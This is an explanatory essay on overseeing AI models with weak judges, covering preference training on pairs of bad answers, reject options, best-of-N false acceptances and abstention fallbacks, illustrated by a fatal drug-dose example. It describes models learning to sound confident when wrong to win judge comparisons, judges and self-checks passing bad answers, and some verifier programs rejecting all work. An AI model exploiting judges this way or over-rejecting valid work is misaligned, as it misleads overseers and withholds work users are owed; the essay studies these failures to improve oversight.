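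Training can make ordinary answers adversarial without anyone intending it. If training rewards the answers that win comparisons, and judges favour a confident tone, the model will learn to sound more confident, including when it is wrong.

Averaging over many questions doesn't protect against this. Remeli and Hardt found that comparisons can rank models accurately, but Tripathi and colleagues showed that style can distort such a ranking. They took the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench and made their answers more assertive. All three climbed considerably when the judge compared answers, while the ranking based on scores changed much less. The ranking based on scores may still have been inaccurate, since it had GPT-4 among the bottom three of the six models, although GPT-4 was widely regarded as the strongest.

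A more capable judge helps if it can see the real difference between the answers. LLMBar's adversarial pairs hardly misled GPT-4o, which could usually find the definite fault in the worse answer. On MT-Bench, where there was often no such fault, Tripathi's judges with 70 billion or more parameters flipped as often as the small ones. A judge weaker than the model it oversees will often be in a similar position, because it may not know enough to recognize a fault that exists.

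Scoring answers separately doesn't give such a judge the knowledge it lacks. *RankJudge* (2026) had models judge pairs of good and deliberately flawed conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good ones more than 4 points higher on average, but for the three weakest judges the gap was less than 1 point. If one of those judges applied a pass mark, it would pass many of the flawed conversations or reject many of the good ones. The judge who doesn't know the right dose has the same problem. If it scores the drafts separately, the confident one no longer wins, but both drafts pass with a 4.

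## Training on comparisons when both answers are bad

When a judge has ranked two fatally flawed drafts, the developer has to decide whether to train on the ranking. The judge may well have picked the better draft, but training on that choice rewards a fatally flawed answer for being better than another. Two widely used kinds of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group-relative methods, learn from the differences between answers to the same prompt, so they treat a pair of bad answers like a pair of good ones. Models can still improve when trained on such data, sometimes by a lot.

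### How DPO widens the gap

DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for reference. For each pair, it calculates how likely the frozen copy and the model in training each are to write the preferred answer, A, and the rejected answer, B. An answer's implicit score is

score = β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the frozen copy)

where β is a constant chosen by the developer. The penalty for the pair is the Bradley–Terry penalty used to train reward models, and training adjusts the language model's weights to reduce it.

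The table shows three possible states of the model, with β at 0.1.

| | Change in log-probability of A | Change in log-probability of B | Scores of A and B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.69 |
| A rises, B falls | +10 | −20 | 1 and −2 | 0.05 |
| Both fall | −10 | −40 | −1 and −4 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the model has become about 22,000 times less likely to write the answer the judge preferred. The penalty is the same as in the row above because the gap between the scores is 3 in both rows.

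Training can make A less likely, even though every update is meant to raise A and lower B, because both answers depend on the same weights. Suppose one weight makes the model more inclined to write "3,000 milligrams", and draft A contains that phrase once while draft B contains it twice. Lowering the weight by one unit subtracts 1 from A's log-probability and 2 from B's. This shifts the difference in A's favor, so training lowers the weight, and A becomes less likely as a result.

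Here the side effect is welcome, because both drafts recommend a fatal dose. But if both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. The penalty for this pair doesn't depend on which ones, so the model could move towards recommending 300 milligrams or 4,000.

Researchers call this side effect likelihood displacement. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) links it to pairs whose answers are close in quality, and suggests that small differences between similar answers make the updates unstable. The paper uses DPO only on pairs with a clear gap in ratings. On the remaining pairs, it uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer directly. This raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%. The approach is risky when both answers are bad, however, because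 the model learns to copy the preferred answer, including the fatal dose.

### How GRPO grades on a curve

Group-relative methods use new answers that the model writes during training. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker gives each answer a reward.
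3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. It also limits how far the model can move in one update.

Suppose two groups of answers receive rewards from 0 to 1, and an answer needs 0.5 to be acceptable. Every answer in the first group fails, and every answer in the second passes.

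| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.087 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.087 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

The advantages are identical, so training reinforces the failing answer that scored 0.3 as strongly as the good one that scored 0.9. It also discourages three acceptable answers as strongly as three terrible ones. The judge in this example scored answers on an absolute scale, but subtracting the average removed that information.

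Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gap as well. Rewards of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 would give the same four advantages, although the best answer is barely better than the rest. Some developers leave out the division, which preserves the size of the gap but not the level.

A good argument for grading this way is that the standard rises with the average as the model writes more answers worth 0.3. In a later group with rewards of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, an answer worth 0.3 has an advantage of −0.58. The model therefore has to keep improving to earn positive advantages, much as Christiano expected of training on comparisons. But if every draft recommends 3,000 milligrams and gets the same reward, every deviation from the average is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

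GRPO is safer with a reliable pass/fail checker. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, only passing answers can have a positive advantage. When every answer fails, training doesn't favor one failure over another, but it also doesn't move the model from terrible answers toward nearly correct ones.

### Weak answers can improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for training on comparisons between poor answers. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is better than what the model already writes. Learning to prefer the better answer could improve the model, even though imitating that answer would make it worse.

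Geng and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in their main experiment. Its developers at the Allen Institute for AI had trained it further with DPO, using answers from much larger models that had been scored by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with pairs of answers from two small models, in which the preferred answer always came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Qwen 2.5 3B had about the same average score as Tülu on eleven benchmarks (57.5 against 57.2).

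Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original data. Pairs from Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter and 0.5-billion-parameter models raised it from 57.2 to 59.3, although the better of those two models scored 11.4 points below Tülu.

The team assumed that the larger model's answer in each pair was better, without having a judge compare the two. GPT-4o's preferences matched this assumption 80.5% of the time, and relabelling the best dataset with those preferences gave a similar average (62.9). The training data therefore contained useful information about quality, although nobody had checked whether any of the answers was acceptable.

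Two control experiments make it more likely that the gain came from the difference in quality. In the first, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2.

The second was about the number of bold section headings in an answer, which the team could count. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 per answer. The table shows how many it wrote after different kinds of training.

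| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

This is strong evidence for the hypothesis, since no answer in the training data had as many headings as the model already wrote. It also shows a danger, because the pairs indicated that more headings were better but not how many were enough. After learning to prefer three headings to two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, which a reader who wanted somewhat more structure would find unusable.

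The same could happen with doses. If the preferred answer in every pair is the lower of two overdoses, the model learns from those pairs to recommend less, but not to stop at 300 milligrams.

### Why the difference can be right when both answers are wrong

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple yes/no classifier. In their setting, a classifier is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. Two teachers label the same examples, and the student learns to prefer the more accurate teacher's labels. This pushes the student's arrow roughly along the difference between the teachers' arrows.

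Suppose one teacher is right 60% of the time, the other 53%, and the student 70%. Imitating either teacher would make the student worse. But the better teacher's arrow points more towards the correct arrow, so subtracting the other teacher's arrow from it leaves a difference that points partly towards the correct arrow. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. With enough dimensions, those errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's own, so they do little harm at first. The student improves if training stops before it has fitted too many of them.

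The proof allows the teachers to be much weaker than the student, as long as the difference between them is informative. An error that both teachers share cancels when one arrow is subtracted from the other. This cancellation can help a weaker judge order answers, but it limits what training can teach. If both drafts recommend 3,000 milligrams, preferring the better-organised one can teach the model about organisation, but not about the dose.

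The experiments also used answers that were weak mainly compared with other models' answers. GPT-4o gave the preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 3B an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for those in the original Tülu data. Many of the Qwen answers were probably good enough to use. The gains therefore don't show what would happen if every answer in the dataset were unacceptable.

When the team trained Tülu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, performance generally rose with the gap between the answers' average scores, up to a gap of about 0.55 points. But training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model made it worse than before training. Both answers became less likely in these runs, and the team suspects that this was especially harmful because both were much better than Tülu's own, so training suppressed good behaviour.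 If both answers were bad, making them less likely might do less harm or even help, but the team didn't test this.

### Training only on wrong answers

In an earlier study, *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) used only wrong answers. They had three models answer questions from four tasks, threw away every correct answer, and formed pairs from the rest. Each task had a rough measure of how wrong an answer was. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11.

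Judges could rank the wrong answers, but not very reliably. When GPT-4o compared two wrong answers directly, it picked the less wrong one 56.2% of the time. Keeping only the verdicts that were the same in both orders raised accuracy to 62.4%. Having GPT-4o score the answers instead, and keeping only the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps, raised it to 70.9%.

The team then trained Llama3-8B with DPO on 4,000 of these pairs. They repeated this with eight sets of pairs, varying how they chose the winner and whose answers they used. On average, accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points across the four tasks.

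| Task | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training (range over the eight sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Filling blanks from factual clues | 55.5% | 56.5–62.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 66.9% | 66.0–69.8% |
| Shortest paths | 14.2% | 17.9–30.3% |
| Writing biographies | 2.7% | 4.3–12.9% |

A model can therefore learn to give more right answers even when this training includes none. Filtering out every wrong answer would have left nothing to train on. But on the last two tasks, even the best trained model still failed most of the time. In the biographies that remained wrong, the share of supported facts rose from 53% to at most 70%. The comparisons helped the model improve, but measuring how often it was right still required an answer key.

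The study leaves some doubt about what caused the gains. More accurate preferences didn't reliably produce larger gains in accuracy. Even preferences based on the task's own measure of wrongness, which used the answer key, often did worse than GPT-4o's imperfect ones. If the gains came only from learning which wrong answer was better, more accurate preferences should have helped more. The test sets were also small, with roughly 60 questions for three of the tasks and 38 for the common-sense one, so the ranking of the eight preference sets is uncertain. On two related tasks that the training hadn't covered, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on average.

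Pairs with one right answer were usually more useful than pairs with two wrong ones. On the three tasks where Yao and colleagues tried both, the best set of pairs with a right answer raised accuracy by 13.4 points on average, about twice as much as the best wrong-only set. On shortest paths, however, the best wrong-only set did slightly better, at 30.3% against 26.8%. Developers who have correct answers should generally use them, but those who don't can still gain some accuracy by training on ranked wrong answers.

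### Do better pairs teach more?

A developer with plenty of comparisons might keep only the pairs whose preferred answer meets a minimum quality standard. Whether this helps training depends on how much the answers' absolute quality matters, apart from the gap in quality between them. Two direct tests of this support different conclusions.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found that DPO worked much better when the preferred answers had high absolute scores. They collected answers from 17 open models and had Llama-3.1-70B score each one separately from 0 to 9. They divided pairs of answers into three groups by the preferred answer's score: 8 or more, exactly 7, and 6 or less. The score gaps between the two answers had the same distribution in each group, so the top group might include a pair scored 9 and 7, and the bottom group a pair scored 3 and 1. After DPO, the model trained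 on the top group scored an average of 9.35 points higher across several benchmarks than the one trained on the bottom group. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the difference was 17.1 points. The pattern was the same when a Qwen model did the scoring.

Pang and colleagues found that whether the answers in a pair scored high or low had only a small and inconsistent effect. They took 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same high score and 2,000 in which both had the same low score, then trained two models on each set with DPO. The table gives the percentage of the models' answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's, with the length-adjusted figure in brackets.

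| Model | Before DPO | After high-scoring pairs | After low-scoring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.2 (3.7) | 6.3 (2.7) | 7.6 (2.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 1.2 (2.4) | 2.4 (4.2) | 1.9 (3.3) |

Training on low-scoring pairs worked slightly better for Llama, while training on high-scoring pairs worked slightly better for Mistral. These differences could easily be noise, since they amount to ten or fewer of the benchmark's 805 questions in the unadjusted results. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's performance.

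The designs differ mainly in the quality gap within each pair. He and colleagues kept a gap and tested whether a model learned more from it when both answers were good than when both were poor. Pang and colleagues removed the gap, so the "preferred" answer scored no higher than the other. DPO then had no difference in rated quality to learn from, whether the answers were good or poor. This resembles the experiment with headings, in which preferring one answer with three headings to another with three had almost no effect. Pang and colleagues' result doesn't show that absolute quality is unimportant when the answers in a pair do differ in quality.

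The studies also used different starting models, datasets and benchmarks. He et al. used larger training sets, with 30,000 pairs in the standard set-up. Their result is therefore more relevant to ordinary preference data, where the judge usually sees a difference. But it doesn't completely isolate absolute quality, because sorting by score can also sort the prompts. A prompt that all 17 models answered badly would contribute pairs only to the bottom group.

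He and colleagues' result also fits *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which training on weak answers succeeded with the same starting model. Geng and colleagues found that improving the preferred answers helped until they matched the level of the model being trained, and made little difference beyond that. In He and colleagues' data, the starting model's own answers scored 6.69 on average, and every preferred answer in the bottom group scored below that. The 9.35 points may mostly measure the harm from training on answers worse than the model's own. When He and colleagues raised the scores of the preferred answers in an ordinary mixture of pairs, the average rose by only 1.4 points.

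Where the answers come from can matter even more. In another test by He and colleagues, every preferred answer came from another model and every rejected one from the model in training. The trained model averaged 15.9 over three benchmarks, compared with 29.4 when its own answers could be either preferred or rejected, and about 16.9 before any DPO. The team attributes the low score to the DPO loss, which in this setup keeps suppressing what the model would normally write. Training can therefore go badly even when the preferred answers score highly.

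Scoring answers separately produced better training pairs than judging them together. Training on pairs built from separate scores gave an average of 43.5, against 41.5 when the judge saw both answers and scored them side by side. Separate scores also record how good each answer was, so a developer can use them to find pairs in which both answers were bad, even though DPO does not use this information.

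### Labelling each answer desirable or undesirable

A developer can also train on absolute labels without forming pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method from 2024 named after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses, needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. It uses the same implicit score as DPO but compares it with a reference point, z, instead of another answer's score. The reference point is an estimate of how far the model has moved from its frozen copy overall. Leaving out the weights that balance the two kinds of label, the penalties are

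desirable answer: 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − z)))

undesirable answer: 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−(z − score)))

Training is therefore meant to raise the scores of desirable answers above z and lower those of undesirable answers below it. Suppose both drug-dose drafts are labeled "undesirable", and their scores fall from 0 to −3 while z stays at 0. The KTO penalty for each falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. The DPO penalty for the pair doesn't change, because the gap between their scores is the same.

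Labelling both drafts undesirable trains the model to write both less often, but it doesn't teach the model that draft A is better or that the right dose is 300 milligrams. If every answer a developer had were undesirable, training would push the model away from them all without giving it a good answer to learn from. The labels also have to be right, since KTO reinforces a fatal answer if a lenient grader labels it desirable.

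In a recent comparison by Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.4% of cases when trained with DPO and 4.3% when trained with KTO, after adjusting for length. With Mistral-7B, the figures were almost equal, at 5.1% and 5.0%. On a second benchmark, which scores answers out of 10, KTO did slightly better than DPO with Llama (6.03 against 5.94) and worse with Mistral (4.56 against 5.14).

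These figures favour DPO overall, but they provide little evidence about absolute labels. The training data consisted of preference pairs, so the "desirable" answers were presumably the winners and the "undesirable" ones the losers. Draft A would then be labelled desirable because it beat draft B. A proper test would label every answer against a fixed standard, so both answers in a pair could be undesirable, and then count how many of the trained model's answers met that standard.

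## Letting the judge reject every candidate

When a comparison form lets the judge reject every answer, choosing one shows that the judge prefers it to the others and considers it good enough to use. Rho and Lee train a reward model on these choices, including the rejections, which NVIDIA's team had excluded from HelpSteer2-Preference. They call rejecting every answer the outside option, a term from economic models of consumer choice, where it usually means buying nothing.

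### Rejection gets a score of zero

The model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of answers and gives rejection a fixed score of 0. If answer i has the score R_i, the chance that the judge chooses it is

P(choose i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + sum of exp(R_j) over all the answers)

The 1 is exp(0), the term for rejection, so the chance of rejecting everything is 1 divided by the same denominator.

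Adding a constant to every answer's score still leaves the odds between the answers unchanged, but it now changes the predicted chance that the judge rejects them all. The table shows this for the three pairs of scores that comparisons alone couldn't tell apart.

| Scores of A and B | Chance that the judge picks A, if it picks either | Chance that the judge rejects both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 11% |
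| 1 and −1 | 88% | 24% |
| −8 and −10 | 88% | 99.96% |

Judges who know the right dose would reject both drafts almost every time, and only the last row predicts that. Training on their choices would therefore push both scores far below zero.

The score R_i is the log odds that the judge chooses answer i rather than rejecting everything. If the judge sees only one answer, a score of 0 means a 50% chance of acceptance, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Rho and Lee count an answer as acceptable in its context if its score is positive.

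When the judge rejects every candidate, the developer learns that it found every answer on the form unacceptable. A choice is less informative because the losing answer may or may not be acceptable.

Developers have to keep rejections in the data at their natural frequency. Suppose judges choose each of two answers 10% of the time and reject both 80% of the time. A developer who prefers balanced data might discard rejections until they make up half of it. This would raise every score by log 4, or about 1.39, according to a formula that Rho and Lee take from earlier work on choice models. An answer with a true score of −1 would get 0.39 and count as acceptable. Rho and Lee recommend treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the model writing the answers needs more training.

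### Whose threshold, and which alternatives

The model assumes that all answers to a prompt share one threshold. The threshold can be high for a question about a drug dose and low for a request for a poem. A score measures how far an answer is above or below its prompt's threshold, so a dosage answer and a poem that both score 0.5 clear their thresholds by the same amount but needn't be equally good.

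The threshold also depends on who judges. Suppose 60% of the judges don't know the right dose and would accept draft A by itself, while the other 40% would reject it. The odds of acceptance are 1.5, so the draft gets a score of log 1.5, or about 0.41. A fatal draft would then count as acceptable even though the reward model had learned the judges' standard correctly.

The formula also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Take an answer with a score of −2, which a judge would accept 12% of the time if it were the only one. With eight such answers, the formula predicts that the judge will choose one of them 52% of the time. With 32, it predicts 81%. This is reasonable if each answer gives the judge a new chance to find something acceptable. But if all 32 answers are near copies that recommend 3,000 milligrams,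 a judge who rejects one will reject them all, and the figure should stay near 12%.

Near copies can even change the sign of a score. Suppose judges accept an answer 60% of the time when they see it alone, and accept one of the two 60% of the time when they see it beside a near copy. The formula gives the answer a score of about 0.41 when fitted to the single answers. When fitted to the pairs, it divides the acceptances between the two copies and gives each about −0.29, so an answer that most judges accept counts as unacceptable. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation for their purpose and recommend a richer model where the alternatives are correlated. Drafts that one model writes for the same prompt will often be correlated.

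Model judges may depart from the formula in other ways. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. When he removed the most probable correct option, the average probability of the next correct one differed from what independence predicts by 1 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. He also gave the models five identical copies of a correct option. Each copy should have received 20%, but the gap between the highest and lowest averaged 17 to 79 points, and two of the three models usually chose the first copy. An overseer with a model judge should therefore check whether moving the reject option elsewhere on the list changes how often the judge chooses it.

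### More candidates bring more false acceptances

A correct zero point isn't enough if the overseer generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The reward model will overrate some bad answers, and picking the highest score favours those. Suppose all N answers are bad, and a check wrongly passes each with a 5% chance, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 34% for N = 8 and 81% for N = 32. To keep that chance at 5% for N = 32, the check could wrongly pass only about 0.16% of bad answers, or one in 620.

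Independent mistakes are the worst case for a given average error rate. If the check instead passed every bad answer on 5% of prompts and none on the others, the chance of passing at least one would stay at 5% however many answers the model wrote. Real judges fall between these two cases. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges.

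Some of the N answers may also be good, but Rho and Lee argue mathematically that false acceptances still become more common as N grows if acceptable answers are rare enough. An extra bad answer can replace a good one as the top-ranked answer, but it can't turn a false acceptance into a correct result. On easier prompts, a larger N also adds more good answers that compete with the bad ones.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for a simpler system, which returns one of the accepted answers at random and returns nothing if the check accepts none. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, τ the share of right answers that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance of returning a right answer is

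(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the check accepts anything. Suppose only 1% of the model's drafts for the nurse give the right dose, and the check accepts 90% of right drafts and 5% of wrong ones.

| Drafts | Returns a right dose | Returns a wrong dose | Returns nothing |
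|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 8 | 6% | 32% | 62% |
| 32 | 13% | 72% | 15% |

However many drafts the model writes, only 15% of those the check accepts are right. Extra drafts mostly replace silence with wrong doses.

### A pass mark that rises with the number of answers

Rho and Lee's remedy is to demand a higher score from the best of many answers than from a single one. Their procedure, best of mini-N in-loop, divides a budget of answers into batches:

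1. The model writes one batch, such as 16 answers out of a budget of 32.
2. The reward model finds the highest-scoring answer written so far.
3. If that score is above the pass mark for the number of answers written so far, the system returns the answer and stops.
4. Otherwise, the model writes another batch. If the budget runs out, the system returns nothing, or the best answer if the developer prefers.

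The pass mark t for N answers comes from the equation

[F(t)]^N = F(0)

where F(t) is the share of answers to hard prompts that score t or less. The left side is the chance that all N answers score t or less. The right side is the chance that a single answer scores 0 or less. Setting them equal gives the best of N answers the same chance of passing as one answer had with a pass mark of 0. If F(0) were 95%, the pass mark for 32 answers would be the score that only 0.16% of answers to hard prompts exceed. In the experiment, the pass marks were 0.26 for 4 answers, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

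To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee generated 150 answers to each candidate prompt and counted how many scored above 0. A prompt qualified if a statistical test at the 1% level showed that fewer than 5% of the model's answers to it were acceptable, which meant that at most one of the 150 could score above 0.

The weakness is that the reward model itself decides which prompts are hard. If it wrongly treats 3,000 milligrams as a normal dose, it gives the fatal drafts positive scores, so the nurse's prompt looks easy and its scores don't affect the pass mark. The calibration can correct for the occasional score that is too high by chance, but it misses prompts on which the reward model consistently overrates bad answers. (The procedure also checks once per batch. With two batches, the chance of passing something on a hard prompt can be up to twice what the equation allows.)

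### How much the guardrail withheld

Rho and Lee tested this with film reviews. They trained a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to continue a review in a positive tone. They used an existing sentiment classifier's score, from −1 to 1, as the true score of each continuation and counted anything above 0 as acceptable. To simulate a human judge who could pick one of two continuations or reject both, they gave rejection a score of 0, added random noise to all three scores, and recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices.

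With ordinary best-of-N, the average true score improved between N = 1 and N = 32, but the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model scored above 0 rose from 104 to 210. Using two batches of 16 with the rising pass mark, a set-up called the alignment guardrail, reduced that number to 63. The table gives the full counts.

| Best answer found | Best-of-32, pass mark 0 | Guardrail, two batches of 16 |
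|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and passed | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable but passed | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable but rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable and rejected | 177 | 336 |

The paper emphasises the 70% fall in false acceptances and doesn't state how many prompts the guardrail would leave unanswered. The counts imply 884 out of 2,000, or 44%, compared with 251 for best-of-32 with a pass mark of 0. Of those 884 prompts, 548 had an acceptable answer that the guardrail rejected. It therefore prevented 147 false acceptances but lost 486 acceptable answers, about 3.3 for each bad one it stopped. (The paper mentions 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000, so the percentages are safer than the totals.)

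That tradeoff would make sense for drug doses but not for film reviews. A developer who cares more about speed can leave the pass mark at 0 and stop after the first batch that contains a passing answer. This cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, with 225 false acceptances.

The simulated judge followed the same formula that the reward model used, so the experiment shows only that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The threshold for rejection was a score of 0 on every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether a reward model can learn thresholds that vary between prompts. The simulated judge was also very noisy, and would have chosen one of the two continuations 42% of the time even if both had the lowest possible score. A judge weaker than the model it oversees may be unable to recognise a correct answer, even though a small model can learn to recognise a positive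 tone.

### Adding an abstention to the candidates

Another approach is to add an acceptable fallback to the candidates, such as "I can't confirm this dose, so please ask a pharmacist." The judge compares the candidates as usual, and a draft reaches the nurse only if it beats the fallback. The fallback sets the pass mark for that prompt, as the pharmacist's reference answer did earlier. The judge needs no new form or formula, but it has to rank an honest abstention above a wrong answer and below a right one.

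Many reward models don't choose an abstention when they should. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark in which responses must rely on supplied documents. When the documents didn't contain the answer, Ministral-8B, a general-purpose model, preferred the abstention in only 30% of pairs. Skywork-Reward-8B, a specialised reward model, did so in 2%. Either model, used as the judge, would rarely choose a fallback when it was needed.

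The team then built training data from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with ten passages, which sometimes included the one needed to answer it. Four language models wrote responses, and a fifth labelled each response as an answer or an abstention and assessed the answers. The team preferred answering to abstaining when the necessary passage was included, and abstaining when it was missing. Of the 1,220 resulting pairs of responses, answering was preferred to abstaining in 610 and abstaining to answering in 347, while the rest compared two answers.

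Several models were trained with DPO on a mix of these legal pairs and pairs from ContextualJudgeBench. The table shows how often one of them, Ministral-8B, preferred the right response after training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| General, evidence missing (should abstain) | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| General, evidence present (should answer) | 74.4% | 93.0% |
| General, all pairs | 56.8% | 72.7% |
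| Legal, all pairs | 59.3% | 84.9% |

The first two rows are the most useful because a model that always preferred to abstain would score 100% on one and 0% on the other. Ministral improved on both, although each row covers only about 50 pairs.

The legal result is harder to interpret. In the original legal pairs, abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and competing answers about 100, so a model that preferred short responses could seem to prefer abstaining. The team rewrote many responses to make the lengths more similar. Without this step, Ministral reached only 66.0% on the legal test after training on the same data mixture.

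But the rewriting changed content as well as length. Where a good answer had competed with an unnecessary abstention, the team replaced the abstention with a confident answer written without the documents. An abstention in the rewritten data was therefore usually the right choice, so a model could do well by favouring abstentions in general. The legal test can't reveal this habit because the team rewrote its pairs in the same way. The general benchmark can, and Ministral scored 93.0% there on pairs where it should answer, which suggests that it didn't acquire the habit.

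These tests also compare an abstention with only one answer at a time. In best-of-N sampling, the abstention has to beat every bad answer. If it beat each one 78% of the time, independently, it would beat all of eight bad answers only 14% of the time. The real figure would be higher because the same abstention is in every comparison, but adding bad answers can only reduce it. A fallback therefore also needs to account for N, for example by requiring an answer to beat it by a margin that grows with N.

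Franzone and colleagues didn't test whether their reward models lead to better legal answers, and no lawyers checked the labels. When three other language models relabelled the responses, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred response.

### Rejecting too rarely and too often

A judge may not use the reject option even when it should. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. Across 1,118 questions, the share of responses that still chose a wrong option ranged from 9.9% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) to 52.2% (GPT-4.1-nano). The models were answering questions rather than judging another model's work, but choosing from a list of wrong options is much like choosing from a set of bad drafts.

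Ignorance explains only part of this. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option in 20.7% of responses overall. On questions it had always answered correctly when the right option was included, the rate was still 19.4%.

Clear instructions to abstain helped a good deal. On the questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt only described the penalty for wrong answers, and 9.1% when the prompt also told it to abstain if no option was valid. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference, but both penalties were small compared with the four points for a right answer. Even with a two-point penalty, guessing would raise the model's expected score whenever its best option had more than a 33% chance of being right. An overseer worried about fatal doses would want a much higher threshold, and Kim and Jung didn't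 test penalties that large.

Models are also lenient when they check their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a checking error were 56 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones. At that ratio, a model that wrongly rejected 2% of its right answers would accept about 53% of its wrong ones.

Some judges reject far too much. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the test condition, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs in one batch rejected every piece of work, good or bad. These programs caused more than 93% of the false rejections. An overseer can expose a program like this by submitting work known to be good.

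The same model can both abstain when it has the answer and answer when it should abstain. The four models that wrote responses for Franzone and colleagues attempted an answer only 81% of the time when given only the passage they needed. When that passage was missing, they correctly abstained 95% of the time if the other passages were chosen at random, but only about 74% if a keyword search had found passages on similar subjects. Tests with obviously irrelevant material will therefore overstate how reliably a model abstains.

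### What should happen after a rejection

The right response depends on why the judge rejected the answers, which the rating form may not record. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators one label, "Both bad / cannot judge", for pairs of wrong answers and for pairs they couldn't assess. An overseer should give these two reasons separate labels, because the model might do better on another attempt if both answers are wrong, but more answers won't help if the judge can't tell. In machine learning more broadly, a "reject option" usually refers to the second reason. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) defines it as a model declining to make a prediction when its risk of error is too high.

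Resampling makes sense if the model can produce an acceptable answer and the judge can recognise one. Each rejection makes it less likely that both are true. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with a 50% chance that any draft is acceptable, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The first draft has about a 26% chance of being acceptable. If a perfect judge has rejected four drafts, the prompt is probably hard, and the fifth draft has only a 4% chance of being acceptable.

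Real problems vary in difficulty similarly. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B solved the average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. They actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much, since the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80.

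An answer that passes after many failures also deserves less trust. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts check mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. The experts rejected 28% of the passed solutions to problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models checking the same kind of solutions found the same trend but at most half as many errors, so an overseer relying on them would have underestimated how often the verifier was wrong.

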